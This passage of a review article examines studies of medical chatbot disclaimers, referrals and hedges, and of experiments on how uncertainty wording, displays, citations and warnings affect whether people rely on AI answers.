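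For lay users, the extra referrals can come with less information. When Flathers and colleagues asked what to do about binge-eating disorder without mentioning medication, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for the condition, to clinicians in 92% of answers, to caregivers in 36% and to patients in 18%. Across all the answers that mentioned the drug, 29% of those to clinicians included a dose, compared with 2% of those to lay users. References to a prescriber were more common for lay users (72%) than for clinicians (24%). There are good reasons not to give patients doses of a stimulant, but a patient who is told to talk to a doctor without being given the drug's name has less information to bring to that conversation.

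The models cannot verify who is asking, so a patient who copies a line from his medical notes may get an answer meant for a doctor, with fewer cautions and more dosing information.

### Whether disclaimers mark the worse answers

Disclaimers that vary with the asker or the urgency of the case could still be more common on wrong answers. Results from Sharma and colleagues seem to support this. Besides the 500 questions, they gave image-reading models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Across the models, diagnostic accuracy and disclaimer rate correlated at −0.64, so less accurate models tended to use more disclaimers. The correlation was −0.70 for mammograms, but just under −0.5 and not statistically significant for X-rays and skin photographs.

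This correlation is between models, but a user needs to know about the answers of one model. A correlation between models may not hold among the answers of any one of them. In an invented example, three models each give 100 answers and attach their disclaimers at random.

| Invented model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a disclaimer | Right answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 40 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
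| Middle | 20 of 100 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Newest | 10 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

From the oldest model to the newest, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% to 90%, and the disclaimer rate falls from 50% to 25% to 10%, a correlation of almost −1. But each model is wrong equally often with and without a disclaimer, 40% of the time for the oldest, 20% for the next and 10% for the newest. Someone who uses only one of these models would therefore learn nothing from a disclaimer about whether an answer is right. Someone who received a mixture of answers without knowing which model wrote them would learn a little, because a disclaimer would suggest an older, less accurate model.

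Something similar could explain the correlation of −0.64. Newer models tend to read images more accurately, and developers may have dropped the disclaimers for unrelated reasons. The correlation can't show whether disclaimers flag errors within a model. Sharma and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether models drop disclaimers when they are confident but wrong.

The relationship may not hold for text either. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 25 questions about low back pain to ten models and had experts check the answers against clinical guidelines. They counted statements such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" as disclaimers. Their figures give a correlation of only about −0.12 between answer quality and disclaimer rate. ChatGPT 5 Plus, which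 had the best answers, and Qwen3 in its standard mode, which had the second-worst, both included disclaimers in 84% of their answers.

### Images

In the back pain audit, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models five cases with scans. Disclaimers appeared in 207 of 250 text answers (82.8%) but only 14 of 50 image answers (28%). Four models that had disclaimers in at least 84% of their text answers, including ChatGPT 5 Plus, had none in their image answers. Yet the models were much worse at reading scans. Experts judged 88.4% of the recommendations in the text answers to be accurate, but the average score for reading scans alone was 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. A user who took a missing disclaimer as a sign of accuracy would therefore have put more trust in the less reliable answers.

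Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Zhang and colleagues chose them to be difficult. The image and text tasks also required different kinds of answers. Three of the five image tasks required a radiology report, which doesn't usually tell its reader to see a doctor. The text questions came with an instruction to give one recommendation per point, and "see a doctor if the pain gets worse" is an obvious point to include. Not every model followed the pattern, either. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 9 of 25 text answers to 3 of 5 image answers.

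Another study found disclaimers in most answers about medical images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded 15 hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy to three chatbots and asked questions that a worried parent might ask, such as what kind of surgery the child would need. They counted explicit statements that the model couldn't give a diagnosis or formal medical advice. These appeared in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 60.0% of Claude 3.5's. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers when they showed mammograms to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and asked, "What does my mammogram mean?"

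The chatbots interpreted the X-rays despite their many disclaimers. Claude reported double hip replacements in five images of children who had not had the operation, and Gemini described surgical clips that weren't there. Kamgaing Wappi and colleagues don't report whether those answers had disclaimers. GPT-4o put disclaimers on 97% of its answers, so users could hardly use them to pick out the bad ones.

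The 2025 average that Sharma and colleagues give for images also needs correcting. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for the four 2025 models average about 10%, so the rate probably fell by about half, not 95%. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Two of the other models included none, and the third included them only for 3.1% of skin images.

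### Disclaimers and harmful answers within one model

To find out whether disclaimers flag bad answers, an audit needs to record whether each of a single model's answers is bad and whether it has a disclaimer. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, come closest to doing this. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye problems in a patient's words and entered each one five times into the free versions of the two chatbots. They then judged whether each answer could cause harm, for example by making an urgent problem seem less urgent. Half of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's were potentially harmful. Disclaimers appeared in 41% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 58% of DeepSeek R1's.

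For each eye problem, they compared the share of answers with a disclaimer to the share that were potentially harmful. If disclaimers appeared mainly where answers were more dangerous, the two shares would rise together. For DeepSeek R1, they were almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.07, calculated from their figures). For ChatGPT-4o, the correlation was weakly negative (about −0.51), so problems with fewer disclaimers tended to have more harmful answers. With only ten problems, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

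Disclaimers worked badly as a warning for two of the problems. For a scratched cornea, all ten answers were potentially harmful, but DeepSeek R1 attached a disclaimer every time and ChatGPT-4o never did. For sudden double vision, nine of the ten answers were potentially harmful, and none had a disclaimer.

DeepSeek R1's disclaimers also seem to have depended only on the question. For nine of the ten problems, it attached one to all five answers or to none. Such a disclaimer can't help users tell a harmful answer from a harmless one to the same question. The pattern also shows, to within one answer, how many potentially harmful answers had disclaimers. Either 10 of the 29 answers with a disclaimer (34%) and 9 of the 21 without (43%) were potentially harmful, or 11 (38%) and 8 (38%) were. In the terms of the 100-answer example in the first section, the disclaimer was at best equally common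 on harmful and harmless answers, so seeing one gave the user no reason for extra caution.

The rates for ChatGPT-4o can't be calculated as precisely from the published totals. Between 20% and 55% of its answers with a disclaimer were potentially harmful, compared with between 48% and 72% of those without one, depending on which answers had the disclaimers. Answers with a disclaimer could therefore have been potentially harmful slightly more often than those without, but across most of the possible range they were harmful less often.

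In the Kawasaki audit, Yan and colleagues found invented or distorted information in 12.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the doctor's version, where it gave the fewest cautions, and in 4.0% of its answers to the parent's version, where it gave the most. But it invented nothing when asked plainly, though only a quarter of those answers included cautions. The answers for doctors were also the longest and the most often completely correct (81.3%, compared with 62.7% for parents). Their extra detail probably left more room for both correct and invented information, and the lack of cautions may have had nothing to do with the inventions.

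If an audit counts an answer as unsafe because it lacks a referral, a later finding that unsafe answers have fewer referrals is true by definition. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compares four chatbots' advice on straightening teeth with expert consensus and reports a safety concern in 56 of 160 answers. In 38 of them, the concern was partly that the chatbot hadn't sent the user for an examination that the case required. Coders noted overconfident wording in at most 24 of the 56 unsafe answers and in none of Copilot's 17, so advice can be unsafe without sounding overconfident.

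Even the study of eye problems has some of this difficulty. The researchers judged harm themselves, and an answer that plays down the need for a doctor is potentially harmful and also less likely to contain a firm referral. But they counted only statements about the model's limits as disclaimers, so that count overlaps less with the harm ratings. In a stronger audit, one group of experts would mark factual errors in answers with the caveats removed, and another group would record the caveats.

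### From audited answers to actual users

The three largest audits queried models through the programming interfaces that developers provide for other companies' software. Flathers and colleagues sent a single message with no standing instructions, and Reis and colleagues gave only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Consumer chatbots add their own instructions and safety filters, and often memory and web search, any of which could change the caveats. The interfaces also leave out the fixed notice beneath the chat window, so someone using the app may see a general warning beside an answer that an audit counts as having no disclaimer. The studies of answers about eyes, backs and hips used consumer products, but none included more than 300 answers.

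In real conversations, people may also respond to a referral by asking a second question or mentioning that they have already seen a doctor. Knebel and colleagues sent a follow-up asking how urgent the visit was or whether one was necessary, but most of the other audits covered only the first answer.

Most audits record whether a caveat is present but not how easy it is to notice. In the study by Reis and colleagues, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each included a referral to a doctor in 89% of their answers, so the two count as equal. But Grok 3's answers averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215, and a referral is easier to miss in a longer answer.

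None of these audits studied readers. Reis and colleagues note that frequent referrals might stop people from treating a serious illness at home or fill clinics with people who don't need to be there. Their data fit either outcome. An audit can show that the answer for the man with weak kidneys included advice to ask a pharmacist, but not whether he read that far or took the tablet first.

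## Experiments with hedges on individual answers

To measure how a hedge affects readers, researchers have to show some people an answer with the hedge and others the same answer without it. The most informative test with medical questions is *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with one quick search.

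Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called AI system A. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers picked the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge instead, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI system. Everyone could search the web.

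| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges cut agreement with the system by about six percentage points and raised accuracy by about nine, both statistically significant changes. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but those could be due to chance. People who had never seen the system still did best. They matched its answers 58.4% of the time without knowing what the answers were, so a large part of the agreement in the other groups didn't come from relying on the system.

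The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall accuracy. Kim and colleagues planned the overall comparisons before collecting data, but they describe the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory, so its results are weaker evidence.

### Why hedges placed at random could help

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave participants no information about whether that answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from greater caution in general. Caution helped because AI system A was right no more than half the time, while people who did their own research were right about three-quarters of the time.

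Some of this caution extended to answers without a hedge. When the system was wrong, participants in the plain group answered correctly 33.0% of the time. In the first-person group, Kim and colleagues found 43.6% when the wrong answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. So most of the improvement appeared even on answers that looked exactly like those in the plain group. The impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers. Participants in that group were correct 32.8% of the time when the wrong answer had no hedge and 48.0% when it had one.

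Participants' reports suggest that hedges prompted some checking. Those in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They reported relying on the system's answer 57.4% of the time when it was hedged and 73.2% when it was not. But recorded clicks on the system's links did not increase for hedged answers. The evidence that hedges changed people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people check.

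When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 participants who had seen hedges said that it had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. This was reasonable but wrong, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Only a few participants gave explanations that would make a hedge easy to ignore, such as one who thought the system was trying to "absolve it of responsibility". The experiment lasted about 20 minutes and gave no feedback, so participants could not discover that the hedges were random. Regular users of such a system might discover this, and might then ignore its hedges.

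The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the plain group and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. Ratings of the system's competence and honesty hardly changed. Some reluctance is reasonable when a system is wrong half the time, but with a more accurate system it could lead people to use worse sources.

Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with users. The experiment didn't test percentages, so it doesn't support the 60% wording. A percentage is also useful only if it reflects how often the system is right.

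### A system that is right nine times in ten

A system that is wrong half the time makes caution look better than it would in ordinary use. The results for right and wrong answers make it possible to estimate what would happen with a better system. If the system is right with probability *r*, participants' expected accuracy is

*r* × (accuracy when it is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

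If the system is right 90% of the time, this gives the plain group 0.9 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 33.0, or about 83.0%.

| Group | System right 50% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| First-person hedges | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 64.4% | 83.8% |
| No AI system | 71.3% | 76.6% |

The advantage of first-person hedges shrinks from about eight percentage points to three. Half of those three points come from questions that the system got right, where the hedged group was slightly more accurate than the plain group (90.2% versus 88.5%). There is no obvious reason random hedges would make people more accurate when the system is right, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Without that difference, the advantage would be about 1.5 points.

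Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group gives a less favourable result.

| Group and type of answer | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong | Expected accuracy if the system is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.9% | 43.6% | 88.0% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 85.5% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 88.6% |
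| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 79.6% |

(Kim and colleagues print 92.2% in one place and 92.9% in another for the top left figure. The lower value changes the result by less than a point.)

In this comparison, a first-person hedge lowers expected accuracy by 2.5 points, and an impersonal hedge lowers it by 9 points. A first-person hedge lowers accuracy by 3.7 points when the system is right and raises it by 8.4 points when the system is wrong, so randomly placed first-person hedges improve accuracy only if the system is right less than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, that threshold is about 57%.

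Comparing groups shows the effect of using a system that sometimes hedges, including any extra care users take with its other answers, while comparing answers within a group shows the effect of hedging one more answer. A small benefit of occasional hedging may therefore remain in a system that is right 90% of the time, but adding hedges to more of its answers at random would probably do harm. Both estimates assume that people would treat a better system as they treated this one.

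A good system would hedge mainly the answers it gets wrong. If it hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, expected accuracy based on the first-person figures would be 88.8%, less than one point higher than with no hedges. The gain is small because wrong answers would be rare and participants still went along with almost half of the hedged ones. But participants had no reason to think the hedges were reliable. In the trivia game described in the section on training, every hedged answer was wrong and players got feedback, and they soon learned to reject almost all of the hedged answers.

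### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Experiments that add hedges at random measure caution, so testing whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones requires a different kind of study. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported one in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They measured two gaps between models and the people who read the models' answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

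Suppose a model is 90% confident in one answer and 50% confident in another, and a reader gives both a 90% chance of being right. The reader's average estimate is 20 points too high, which is a calibration gap. The reader also can't tell which answer is more doubtful, even though the model is less confident in the second.

People generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, according to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If a developer adds two careful paragraphs around a doubtful claim, the added length may therefore cancel the effect of the hedge inside them. Length also confounds any experiment in which the hedged answer is longer than the plain one, though Kim and colleagues largely avoided this by changing only the opening words.

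Steyvers and colleagues then wrote explanations in wording that conveyed low, medium or high confidence and found that the wording changed how confident people were. To estimate what would happen if a model chose the wording according to its own confidence *p*, they used a simple rule with two cut-offs, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>:

- low-confidence wording if *p* is at or below θ<sub>1</sub>
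- medium-confidence wording if *p* is between θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>
- high-confidence wording if *p* is above θ<sub>2</sub>

They applied this rule to estimates that participants had already given, keeping only those from participants who had seen the wording the rule required. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, if the model was 40% confident on a question, they would keep only the estimates from participants who had read the low-confidence version. Both gaps were narrower among the remaining estimates.

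This is good evidence that people can use hedges that track a model's confidence. But it is a simulation, and no participant used a system whose wording always followed the rule. Such a system might do better, because users could learn to depend on its hedges. It might also do worse in practice, since participants only estimated the chance that an answer was right and didn't have to act on their estimates. When a model is confident in a false answer, the rule gives that answer high-confidence wording, which makes it more persuasive.

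Wording that produces moderate reliance is hard to find. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured reliance on dozens of openings, and most expressions of doubt had almost the same effect. People relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" and on 8% of those that began "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's". Reliance rose to 16% for an opening that admitted "some uncertainty" before a guess, and the next highest figure was the 52% already mentioned for "I'm pretty sure it's". No opening in the list would lead readers to rely on a third of a model's moderately doubtful answers.

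These rates are also far lower than in the medical experiment, where participants agreed with 73.4% of first-person hedged answers. The tasks explain much of the difference, so no single figure for the effect of a hedge can cover both settings. In the trivia study, anyone who chose to look the answer up counted as not relying on the agent. In the medical experiment, everyone had to give a final yes or no, and anyone who checked a hedged answer and confirmed it counted as agreeing. The trivia agent also gave only the opening words of a reply, while AI system A gave a full answer with links.

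The effect of a hedge may also depend on the rest of the conversation. *Rel-A.I* (2024) proposes judging a model's wording by how much people rely on it, and studies whether warmth and subject matter affect that reliance. If either does, the same "I'm not sure, but" could be a strong warning in a curt reply about drug doses and a weak one after a friendly greeting. The medical experiments in this section kept the subject and tone fixed, so they can't show how well their results would apply to other subjects or tones.

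### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A medical answer usually makes several claims, and a hedge at the start doesn't show which of them is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely helps. Their 192 participants, all graduates in the United States who had used language models and didn't work in medicine, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. As in the 2024 experiment, half of the model's answers were wrong.

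The researchers split participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

- **Whole answer.** A bar showed a single percentage, which the researchers had obtained by asking the model how uncertain it was.
- **Steps.** A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words.** Red shading marked each word according to how improbable it had been when the model wrote it.

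For words of several tokens, the researchers used the length correction described in the section on tests of models. The shading shares the weakness of token probabilities described there, so it can mark a word with many good synonyms as darkly as a doubtful fact.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the system was right | Agreed when the system was wrong | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Answered correctly |
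|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The group with shaded words agreed with the system more often than the group with no display (73.0% compared with 67.4% overall), though a warning should reduce agreement. Agreement rose by about six points whether the answer was right or wrong, so the shading didn't help people tell the difference. Villavicencio and colleagues report that some participants used the shaded words to decide what to check. Participants may have agreed more because seeing only a few red words made the rest of the answer look sound.

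As with the hedges, the result would be different for a more accurate system. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, those who saw shaded words would be correct about 84% of the time, compared with about 79% for those who saw no display and 73% for those who saw a single percentage. The shading would help by making people agree more, whether or not it marked the right words. These are rough estimates, because the researchers found no reliable evidence that any display changed how much more often people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones.

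The diagram of steps had no clear effect on agreement, but it made participants check less. Those who saw it clicked links in 31.8% of tasks, compared with 55.7% for those with no display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues treat this as a risk, since people seemed to rely on the diagram instead of outside sources. One participant who hadn't checked said the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

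Participants with the diagram searched the web in 33.9% of tasks when the system was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. The rate for wrong answers was close to the overall rate in the group with no display, so most of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. If so, the diagram did some of what a selective caveat should do. But their accuracy was no higher, which suggests that many of the searches on wrong answers failed to reveal the error. One participant who described checking carefully and being very confident got half of the questions wrong.

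The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the form of the display, because a bar, a diagram and red shading differ in more than precision. Only the diagram, for example, set out arguments against the answer. The researchers also deliberately left the model's uncertainty scores unchanged, including scores that were too low for wrong answers. The null result for accuracy therefore applies to the scores that models produced in practice, and a display with better scores might improve accuracy.

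### Hedges beside citations

If a hedge makes someone check an answer, the outcome depends on what they find. A citation gives them an obvious place to look, but it may not support the answer. Sohn, Hong and Park combined hedges with good and bad citations in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study presented in November 2025. Participants answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot whose answers sometimes began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was about something else. Participants couldn't search elsewhere.

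Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged answers. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Hedges reduced acceptance by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by about 7 when it matched. The researchers conclude that hedges can discourage people from accepting unsupported answers, and that they affect acceptance of supported answers less.

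The study had only six participants, and its conclusion is much less cautious than its results require. Each combination of hedge and source covered 60 answers, so a fall of 10 percentage points means six fewer acceptances and a fall of seven means four fewer. The claim that hedges work better with bad citations is based on that difference of two answers.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If they are averages over all answers, then when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. They shouldn't have been able to tell whether a source matched without opening it, unless the name of the link showed this.

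Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers correct and balanced this across the conditions, so an answer with an unrelated source was as likely to be right as one with a matching source. Participants still had good reason to judge answers by their sources, since an unrelated page doesn't support a claim, but Sohn and colleagues don't report whether doing so led participants to more correct answers.

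The increase in checking from 30% to 70% conflicts with the medical experiment, where recorded clicks didn't rise. In the quiz, participants could check an answer only by using the source, while those in the medical experiment could also search the web. The six people in the laboratory study may also have been more diligent than they would be at home. A larger study could settle this by recording both source checks and web searches.

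### Leaving out the doubtful part

Hedges keep a doubtful claim in the answer and leave the reader to decide whether to trust it. A system could instead remove the claim or make it less specific. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these options in an experiment with 148 of their colleagues at IBM. Participants played journalists using an AI system to write about little-known people. Each read four short biographies by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were false on average. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check it on Wikipedia through a link.

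Each participant saw the false details treated in one of five ways. The examples in the table assume that the detail "moving to Paris in 1950" is false.

| Treatment | What participants read | Correct judgements | Belief that the system is trustworthy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "moving to Paris in 1950" | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | The same words, in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
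| Reliable parts highlighted | The same words, with the rest in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | "moving to another country in the 1950s" | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing the false details or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them. Neither did significantly better than leaving the text alone, although both raised trust. Participants rated the shortened answers about as complete as the others. Those who saw doubtful parts highlighted scored lowest and opened the Wikipedia link least often (37%, compared with 58% for untreated text). These two differences from the untreated text could be due to chance, but neither suggests that highlighting helped. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study of programming tools in which users wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

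The task strongly favoured hiding. The statements came from the original biographies, and the shortened text kept the true ones and left out the false ones, so a participant could get every judgement right by accepting only what the text contained. More importantly, the researchers knew which details were false because people had already checked them, and they corrected the vague versions by hand. Chatbots don't have these checks or corrections.

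The benefit of removing doubtful claims depends on how well software detects false ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 40 of them false, and the software flags 30 of the false claims and six of the true ones. Removing everything flagged leaves 64 claims, 10 of them false, so the error rate falls from 40% to about 16% with no effort from the reader. But the 10 remaining errors have no warning, and readers may trust the edited answer more. Six true claims are also lost, which readers could have checked if the software had highlighted them instead.

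A chatbot that leaves out medical claims it is unsure of can omit an important one. Suppose a man with weak kidneys takes lisinopril and asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and the chatbot is unsure whether the combination is dangerous for him. If it leaves out the warning, he may read only that ibuprofen helps back pain and assume it is safe for him. A vaguer warning, such as "ibuprofen can cause problems with some blood pressure drugs", would be safer because it still gives him a reason to ask a pharmacist. A vague reassurance, such as "ibuprofen suits many people", would be less useful because, although true, it still encourages him to take the drug.

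Many questions have a single answer, so withholding the doubtful part means saying "I don't know". The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of when that would be better than a hedge. Its participants who had no AI system are a rough stand-in for people whose system declined to answer. The table combines their results with those of participants who saw first-person hedges, for three probabilities that the system's answer is right.

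| Chance that the system is right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 76.6% |
| 60% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| 30% | 58.4% | 63.2% | 68.7% |

By these estimates, participants would do best with a plain answer when the system is right at least 70% of the time, with a hedge between about 53% and 70%, and with no answer below that. Hedging in that middle range helps by only about one point, which is too small a difference for this experiment to establish. By contrast, withholding an answer that is 90% likely to be right loses about 11 points, and giving a plain answer that is only 30% likely to be right loses about 10.

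Whether withholding an answer helps depends on what people do next. In a paid study that asked participants to find the right answer, those without the system reported searching the web for 92.9% of the questions. Someone with a sore back may not search, and may take the ibuprofen or ask a less cautious chatbot. The cut-offs also treat all mistakes as equally bad. If a false reassurance could damage a kidney and a false warning would only mean another day of back pain, the system should require much higher confidence to give the reassurance without a hedge than to give the warning without one.

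## Experiments with general warnings beside wrong answers

A general warning is the same beside every answer, so developers can add one without knowing which answers are doubtful, as they would need to know to hedge the right claims. Because it doesn't vary, the warning can't help users pick out the wrong answers, but it may make them more cautious about all answers or prompt them to check for themselves. Researchers have tested both ChatGPT's own notice and disclaimers written for experiments, with different results.

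### ChatGPT's own notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. Some students saw the standard warning and others saw none. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the warning didn't change how students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

Medical students can judge a diagnosis better than most people, so one might have expected a reminder to work well on them. But the trial recorded only whether students took the advice, so it could not distinguish those who ignored the warning from those who felt more doubt but kept the diagnosis anyway.

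*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured distrust and persuasion separately. In the first experiment, most of the 603 participants, all adults in the United States, read a one-sided, 529-word article arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the article, with some editing by the researchers. A control group read about a fictional radio host instead. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated text.

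After the misleading article, one group saw ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They agreed with the article's claims about as much as participants who saw no notice (*p* = 0.64). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 5.8 times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had one. The notice also didn't significantly change trust in AI text, but the evidence for no effect was much weaker, at 1.6 to 1.

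Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. Unlike the short notice, the passage lowered people's general trust in AI text, but the article still influenced them as much as it influenced people who had read no passage.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A longer passage about the limits of AI again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement (0.25 standard deviations) was not statistically significant. A 77-word correction after the article reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed common criticisms of the theory. The experiment doesn't prove that the correction works better than the passage, because the difference between their effects could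 be due to chance. Among people who received both, agreement was no longer detectably higher than in the control group.

In both experiments, the misleading article was about as persuasive when the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT as when they attributed it to a human called Alex Kennedy, so being told that an AI wrote it gave readers no measurable protection. This result is relevant to role disclaimers such as "I am an AI, not a doctor", which also identify the author as an AI. But unlike the label "by ChatGPT", that disclaimer adds that the author isn't a doctor, and none of the experiments in this section tested that wording.

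The results may not carry over fully to medical answers. Participants read a finished article outside a chat window, on a political subject where agreement depends partly on values. No one read an accurate article with the notice, so Spearing and colleagues couldn't test whether the notice would also make people reject true claims.

### A disclaimer in every reply from a tutor

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a disclaimer in an experiment with 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. In March and April 2024, the students completed an assignment for bonus marks. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For about half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations as a language model. The wording varied, but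 one example was a request to verify the information because the tutor "may not have full knowledge about your context".

The tutor handled the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. General distrust didn't protect them either, since they had initially rated their trust in the accuracy of chatbots at only 3.15 out of 7 on average.

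| First question | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Changes made to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

The difference in scores is about 0.27 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups also did worse after using the tutor, so Bo and colleagues' conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance is too strong. The only significant difference in the table is in the length of students' messages. The researchers suggest that students who saw disclaimers may have explained their questions more carefully, but longer messages don't show that students checked the answers.

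The tutor also gave misleading help so often that almost any reduction in reliance would have raised scores. A student who ignored it would have kept the original mark. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether students judged the help better or were just more cautious in general. The instruction to add disclaimers may have changed the rest of the tutor's replies too, for example by making them more tentative. A fixed notice outside the reply would not have this effect.

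None of the students mentioned the disclaimer in their written comments. Many wanted a tutor that was guaranteed to be reliable, or at least citations to make its answers easier to check. One wanted assurance that any mistakes copied from the tutor into an exam would count against the tutor.

### The same advice with and without a disclaimer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided the main weakness of the classroom study by using fixed advice, some of it good and some bad. They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed the results of 397. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After a first attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

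One group saw advice that always ended with a similar sentence, telling them to check it and adapt it to their own problem because the chatbot might not know all the circumstances. A control group saw the same advice without that sentence. The researchers counted only cases in which the advice conflicted with the person's first answer, because people who already agreed with the advice had no decision to make.

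For the LSAT, accepting advice meant switching to the suggested option. For the jars, the researchers used the weight of advice:

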